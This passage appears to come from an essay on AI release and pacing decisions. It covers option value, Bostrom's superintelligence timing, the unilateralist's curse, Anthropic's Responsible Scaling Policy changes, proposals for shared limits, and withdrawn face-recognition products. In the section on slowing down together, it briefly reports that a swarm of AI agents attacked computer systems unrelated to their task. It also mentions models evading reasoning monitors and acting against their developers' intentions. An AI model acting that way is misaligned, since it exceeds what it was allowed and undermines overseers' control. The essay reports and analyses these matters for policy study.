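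Whether people can abandon AI also matters. Gans compares how much AI a regulator should adopt in the first period with how much it should adopt if it could not learn. An "optimistic" regulator already expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How regulators learn | If people can abandon AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
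| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

A pessimist may adopt faster, even when adoption is irreversible, because adopting nothing would mean never finding out whether the pessimism was right. A small amount of use might produce enough favorable evidence to justify more.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In their conclusion, they accept that society might learn something from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for things that behave the same way in the real world, as drugs and building materials mostly do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument in Economic Policy,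 lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

The right assumption may therefore differ from one harm to another, even for the same model. Laboratory tests can show whether the software model can break into a copy of a power company's control system, but not how many criminals will try this or how quickly engineers will repair the flaws the model finds. If the test result is bad enough, the AI company may be able to decide without knowing the rest.

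Gans also assumes that full adoption for one period reveals any harm with certainty. His result still holds if a release reveals somewhat less, as long as seeing no harm would change the regulator's mind. It would not if the harm in question is a rare disaster. His case for faster adoption is therefore strong for common harms that appear quickly, but weak for the catastrophic harms that most often lead developers to consider withholding a model.

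Better defences can reduce the need to learn more. If power companies could protect the grid well enough to keep the harm from a dangerous software model below $300 million a month, releasing the model would be right whether or not it was dangerous.

### Learning by gradual deployment

Developers who favour gradual deployment also rely on learning from use. OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, calls this approach "iterative deployment" and has long defended it. Users find flaws that testers missed, while the models are still too weak for those flaws to do much damage. Schools, employers and lawmakers also have time to get used to each model before a stronger one arrives. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover the harms while they can still limit them.

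People can easily change a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools that adopt language models and might be unable to remove them even after finding that they harm learning. Gans points to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the industry then stayed with them. He suggests paying researchers to keep developing alternative kinds of AI, so that there is something to switch to.

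Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For a developer, this favours hosted access over open weights. But even a hosted service becomes harder to withdraw as customers build it into their work. A company could withdraw a software model from a hundred test users with little trouble, but two years later hospitals may be unable to run their computers without it.

A small trial keeps the decision easy to reverse and brings some benefits early. In the previous section, restricted access to the software model was worth $100 million a month. If the company gave vetted engineers access during its three months of tests, the value of waiting would rise from $3,150 million to $3,450 million.

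For a rare disaster, though, a small trial is even less informative than a full release. Restricted access carries only a twentieth of the added risk, so even if the model were dangerous, three months of restricted access would have only about a 0.06% chance of leading to an attack. The vetted engineers could report bugs and bad advice, but we could infer little from their good behaviour about what criminals might do with the same model. Gradual deployment also needs tests in which professionals deliberately try to cause the harm.

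### The timing of superintelligence

A developer might get no chance to correct a mistake with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) nevertheless argues against a long wait. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most disease.

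Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

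which is true for any x below about 97%.

Even when the tolerable risk is high, waiting may be better than launching immediately, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year, so that a year's delay lowers it by about 2 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and loss are almost equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

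| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is long only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. The best delay also depends on people's values. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. It drops to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good.

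Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects the fastest progress just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. It may therefore be best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause is worth more if researchers can also test how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to let the results determine the launch date, launching earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This is another example of option value, in which developers must build the system to learn more but need not release it. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

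He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later pause that they needed more. If work on chips and algorithms continued, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with weaker systems. A short pause could also become permanent. For these reasons he does not treat his calculations as a policy recommendation.

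Critics mostly object to what Bostrom chose to count. In a reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides a longer and better life for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Kulveit thinks the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a planner decide. Another commenter noted that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality.

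The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes similar objections and adds one about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing this. Nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, the way a patient can refuse surgery.

Bostrom replied that he had deliberately examined a single moral view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and that he does not claim it is correct. He thinks it deserves some weight, partly because governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. This is the more important disagreement, because the 97% figure and Jones's results were both calculated without giving extinction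 extra weight.

Counting future generations could justify much longer delays. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. But waiting also exposes humanity to other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the best delay may still be finite. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these threats against the risk from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even larger risk. Binder therefore warns that sharing safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely, since such people might launch a safer system when they would otherwise have waited.

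## Does it help if one developer holds back and others do not?

If another company would soon offer the same capability, withholding a model prevents less harm than the earlier calculations suggest, and the developer may also lose customers to that company. How much less depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would supply the capability if this developer did not. People who think replaceability is high often conclude that restraint by one developer achieves nothing.

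### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, is about people who offer its title as an excuse. A scientist who helps to develop chemical weapons, for example, may say that another scientist would otherwise take the job. If an act is wrong only because of its consequences, and the consequences would be the same if the scientist refused, it is hard to say what the scientist did wrong.

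Glover's best-known example concerns a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, whether or not anyone can notice that share. The same answer applies to developers who each add a little to a large risk.

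In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the work with more enthusiasm. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing. On this view, a developer can have a reason not to be complicit in a harm even when refusing prevents none of it because another developer would cause it anyway. But people who care only about outcomes will give that reason no weight, and they need to know how much harm a refusal would prevent.

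### A rival four months behind

Suppose the company with the software model from the earlier sections can either release it to everyone or withhold it. A full release would bring $300 million of benefits and $400 million of expected harm a month, and a better model will replace it in 24 months. Whatever the company does, a rival will release an equally capable model in four months, and after that a second such model would add neither harm nor benefit.

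Withholding then averts four months of harm, worth $1,600 million, and forgoes four months of benefits, worth $1,200 million. It is still the better choice by $400 million, compared with $2,400 million if there were no rival. The rival makes the difference smaller but does not change which choice is better, because replacement shrinks the harm averted and the benefits forgone in the same proportion. Likewise, if the model did more good than harm, withholding it would still be a mistake, but a smaller one.

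The decision can change if withholding causes a loss that does not shrink as the delay gets shorter. If the company lost its customers for the full two years, and with them the money for safety research worth $600 million to society, withholding would be worse than release by $200 million. Companies make this kind of argument for staying at the frontier, and it depends on a number that they have a strong incentive to overestimate.

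The four months the rival needs may also depend on what the company does. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, which researchers call distillation, or copy methods they have seen succeed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses American regulation and argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If the rival needed ten months on its own instead of four, withholding the software model would be better by $1,000 million.

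A delay is worth more if somebody uses it to prevent harm. Suppose the harm comes entirely from flaws that power companies could repair after four months of work with the model. If the developer releases the model now, the expected harm before the repairs are finished is $1,600 million. If it withholds the model from everyone, the repairs start only when the rival releases its model four months later. The expected harm is still $1,600 million, and society has lost $1,200 million of benefits. But if the developer gives only the power companies access now, they finish the repairs just as the rival's model comes out, and the harm never happens.

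Companies sometimes argue that they should release a capability because a rival is less careful. Releasing it does little to stop attackers, who can still choose the rival's model, but customers who choose the careful company's model instead are better protected from accidents.

Withholding can also serve as a warning. A company that gives up revenue shows that it believes what it says about the danger, which may persuade other developers or a government to act. But rivals also learn from the company's announcement that the capability is possible.

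### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation above assumes that the rival releases the capability, but that release may be a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, is about situations where any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members mean well, whether the action happens depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone is wrongly optimistic.

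Suppose five developers have the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%.

A rule that lets any one developer veto the release shifts the bias from release toward withholding. A dangerous model is then released only if all five developers wrongly judge it safe. But if the model is safe, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it.

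| Who decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A veto is therefore better when a wrong release would be much worse than a wrong refusal. The rules differ less if the developers tend to make the same errors, which is likely when they rely on similar tests. If their errors were identical, every figure in the table would be 10%.

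Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give less weight to their own judgement and more to the group's. In the example, suppose the model was initially as likely to be safe as dangerous, and one developer judged it safe but learns that the other four judged it dangerous. The odds that the four are right are 729 to 1. Real developers seldom know one another's reasons, and a rival may be holding back only because the model is expensive to run. Still, a company about to release something that its competitors have built but not released should find out why.

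The replaceability argument makes the unilateralist's curse worse. A developer that doubts its model is safe may release it anyway because it expects another developer to release a similar one. If five developers all reason this way, all five could release a model that each would have preferred nobody to release.

### How Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

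The commitment always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund trace it back to a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended it to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

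On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that a pause by one developer could make the world more dangerous, because the least careful companies would then set the pace of AI development and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic would not promise to follow alone.

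A company in this position faces George's dilemma. Anthropic's claim goes beyond replaceability: it holds that pausing alone would make things worse, not just that it would make no difference. That is true only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers some evidence for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and reports that after a few such messages those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

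The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is a bad trade for Anthropic to keep up its pace to preserve its influence over other developers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still influence the others. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all of its influence.

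### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since February. In April it added that it might pause even in situations its commitments did not cover. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has an appendix with three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

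| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
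| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the replaceability argument is strongest. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment in the second row. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies. But it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

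Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to a high risk in a published report and justifying deployment anyway will not draw the scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, that breaking a promise to pause would have drawn.

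Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that is honest about what it will do, and they welcome the new reports in which Anthropic must assess overall risk and explain its decisions, though the company still largely assesses itself. If it bases a decision to proceed partly on the risk that competitors already pose, it must publish a comparison with them. If that reasoning is a major factor, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve.

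Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more strongly. He argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic might have had to stop for years to meet the highest security standards in time. Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alarm governments into acting. He thinks that in many cases a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company stopped work because of such evidence, it might seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause could someday be the best option, but he does not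 want to promise one in advance.

The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause would work as a warning, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would delay the harm. The change also led some people to trust Anthropic's other commitments less, because many had understood the original commitment as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. That matters for cooperation between companies, since a developer will hold back in exchange for a rival's promise only if it expects the rival to keep it. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

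OpenAI kept its commitments, but the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival's release. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Two companies with this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other, but a careless third company could lead both to lower theirs towards its own level.

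### Slowing down together

If a limit applied to every developer, no rival could take the place of one that held back. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI development.

In September, Amodei endorsed slowing down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Anthropic took one step of his plan alone, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The other steps require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult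 without government support.

When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the AI race, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. A limit chosen by the leading company could protect its lead as well as the public.

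In his November essay, Amodei proposed a compulsory waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. Anthropic adopted its own waiting period, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it would last only 14 days. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, so it is not surprising that the voluntary period is shorter.

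In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, even if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's postponement of its next big training run by at least six weeks would delay it by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a developer can stop one activity without slowing its overall progress very much.

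Lifland's main objection is that a slowdown within the United States would not be enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

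Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make AI safe. If it takes one year, the United States may be able to slow down on its own and stay ahead. If it takes ten, Chinese companies can build whatever American companies withhold, and a long enough slowdown would require an agreement that includes China. A domestic slowdown might still help, since it would leave Chinese companies less to copy and give negotiators more time.

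### What should a shared limit measure?

Companies also have to agree on what to limit. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be hard.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, even though this helps competitors. He also proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This milestone might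 be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when a form of the loss called log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Models would have taken eleven months to pass through a range that wide at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent one, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

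A model's loss per token also depends on how its developer divides text into tokens, the pieces that models read. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 400. If the page is 500 tokens for one model and 600 for the other, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.67, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noted that an unadjusted limit would therefore put Anthropic at a disadvantage. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference in tokens was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

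Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but objected that loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

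Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would therefore also track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

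Another approach is to limit the computing power companies use for research instead of how capable their models become. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that a cap limit the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They consider this insufficient unless governments use the year to agree on something more lasting. Unlike a limit on finished models, a cap on research also slows the improvement of methods, which reduces the danger Bostrom warned about, a sudden advance after a pause.

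### Has collective restraint worked before?

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that technological restraint is more common than it seems, partly because technologies that people abandon leave fewer traces than those they build. This challenges the belief that nobody gives up a useful technology, which leads some people to doubt that restraint is possible.

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the work could create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed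 them within a few years, when the feared harms had not appeared. The pause was short and had a clear way to end. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on public grants.

Restraint over editing the genes of human embryos was less successful. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Thousands of scientists had held back, but one who disagreed was enough for edited babies to be born, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

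The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and three years later governments opened an international ban for signature. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no system of inspections, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992. For AI, Amodei considers outside evaluators inside each company the key to verifying any agreement, but so far his plan for authoritarian states is only to try to coordinate with them while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

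## When is a capability wrong to offer even if it works?

The calculations in the earlier sections treat harm as something that can go wrong with a useful system. Safeguards, vetting and delays can reduce that kind of harm, but they do not help when the harm comes from the system doing exactly what its customer bought it to do. Suppose a company sells software that identifies members of a religious minority in street camera footage. Improving its accuracy would make it more harmful, and vetting customers would not help because the police force that wants it is the intended customer.

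The people in the footage can also object that nobody asked them. They can't easily avoid walking down the street, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Other systems should stay off the market because they can't do what the seller claims, so they offer no benefit to weigh against the harm.

### Asking whether to build anything

Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, a short paper from 2011, proposed three questions to help designers recognise when a computer is the wrong response to a situation:

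1. Could a low-tech or non-technical approach do equally well?
2. Might the technology cause more harm than the situation it is supposed to improve?
3. Does it solve a version of the problem that a computer can handle, instead of the real one?

One designer suggested putting temperature sensors in a garden to show the owner where to plant tomatoes. Neighbours could give the same advice without the toxic chemicals that sensors contain. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than an ordinary one, but it leaves out the pollution from the battery and the option of buying a bicycle. In one study, churchgoers hesitated over a device for taking notes during services because it might disturb their "inner stillness".

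The questions about alternatives and about the real problem both correct the estimate of B, the benefit, in the formula for net value. For example, the benefit of the sensors is only what they add to a neighbour's advice. Neither question gives a reason to withhold the street-camera software, because it does something the police could not do by hand and solves the problem they actually have. The question about harm applies, but police who see the minority as a threat will answer it differently from the minority.

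In January 2020, Solon Barocas, Asia Biega and colleagues ran a workshop called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy" at a conference on algorithmic fairness in Barcelona. Researchers in the field mostly looked for ways to make systems fairer, but the workshop was about when there should be no system at all. One test is to imagine the system without errors or bias. If the objection to it disappears, the developer has an engineering problem. Camera software that identified every minority equally well would be fairer but still indefensible.

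### Systems that cannot do what is claimed

People who debate the ethics of AI often assume that the systems work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that they should check this first. The paper examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. In Michigan, for example, the MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy.

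Raji and colleagues sort AI failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns in real use, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. A company can often fix an engineering mistake. In 2014, Nest recalled a smoke alarm because people could silence it by accidentally waving a hand, a problem the company could fix by switching off the wave control. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could identify criminals by their faces. Nobody can fix such software, because a face contains no evidence of whether a person will commit a crime.

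Raji and colleagues think many predictive policing tools also attempt an impossible task, because accurate data on when and where crimes occur do not exist. Victims don't report every crime, and police records partly reflect where officers were looking. The large gains in AI capability since 2022 don't solve this problem, because models can't learn from records that don't exist.

Courts, employers and welfare offices also use software to predict what a particular person will do and decide how to treat them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about such software. They found that their seven objections applied to all eight of the important uses they examined, including COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The table illustrates the objections with a court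 deciding whom to release before trial.

| Objection | In the court |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Knowing that a defendant may miss a hearing does not show whether jail or a text-message reminder would work better |
| The data may not measure what matters | Records show arrests, not crimes |
| The training data may not match the people the system judges | A tool that learned from one city's defendants may misjudge another's |
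| Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately | A defendant's behaviour may depend on a job offer that has not come yet |
| Technical fixes do not remove unequal performance between groups | The tool may wrongly label more defendants from one group as dangerous |
| People cannot easily contest the result | A defendant may not know which answer raised the score |
| People may change their behaviour to suit the system | Lawyers may learn which answers lower the score |

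Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful, and they supply questions that people can use to challenge a particular tool. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes similar questions, meant to make organisations discuss and record whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

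The case against these tools is weaker when the alternative is also bad. A judge without the software still has to guess which defendants will return to court, and may guess worse. The objections show that accuracy alone does not justify a tool, but a court should check how well its judges do without it before dropping it.

### Face recognition and emotion recognition

Between 2020 and 2022, four large technology companies gave up some kind of facial analysis. IBM went first, on June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The phrase "general purpose" did not rule out more specialized systems, and in 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a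 £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that compares suspects' faces and fingerprints with a database. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system could not search for faces in video of a crowd.

Two days after IBM's announcement, Amazon barred police from using its face-matching service, Rekognition, for a year, to give Congress time to pass a law. Amazon did not say anything was wrong with the product, although others had. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches, a disproportionate share of them people of color. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon had been promoting the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

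In May 2021 Amazon extended its ban on police use of Rekognition until further notice. The ban covers only face comparison in criminal investigations. When the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon said the service has many features unrelated to faces.

Microsoft announced on June 11, 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. In 2024 it also barred them from using the OpenAI models on its cloud service for face recognition.

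In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew software that inferred people's emotional states from their faces, because experts did not agree on what "emotions" are or whether such inferences hold across different groups of people. It also cited privacy. Existing customers had a year to stop using the software. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. The science is no better there, but a wrong guess about a friend's mood does less damage than one about a job applicant's.

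In November 2021 Meta shut down the Facebook feature that recognised people in photographs and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. Earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook users in Illinois, who said the company had collected their face data without consent.

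Meta had not promised to give up face recognition for good, and in October 2024 it began testing it to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta also planned a feature, Name Tag, that would let people wearing its smart glasses identify those they see. Unlike someone who scans their own face to recover an account, a stranger on a train can't agree to being identified by another passenger's glasses, and may not even notice them.

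The companies' stated reasons help explain how long they stayed away, though four companies are too few to establish a pattern. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for a law on police use, so their decisions were delays. Meta cited public concern and unclear rules, and returned with uses it expected to worry people less. Microsoft's doubts about emotion recognition concerned the task itself, so a new law would not resolve them. Police also had other suppliers, such as Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web and kept selling to them.

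Campaigners had pressed Amazon for about two years before it acted. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana, 2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harms. It finds that campaigns go through six phases, which can repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. With Rekognition, the ACLU found and publicised the false matches, and Amazon argued with its critics about thresholds before eventually deciding on a pause. Rekognition never reached the death phase, because it is still on sale to other customers.

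A campaign's outcome depends on the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as on the technology. But because Johnson and colleagues studied cases that ended in abandonment, their work can't show how often campaigns fail.

### Anthropic's two limits

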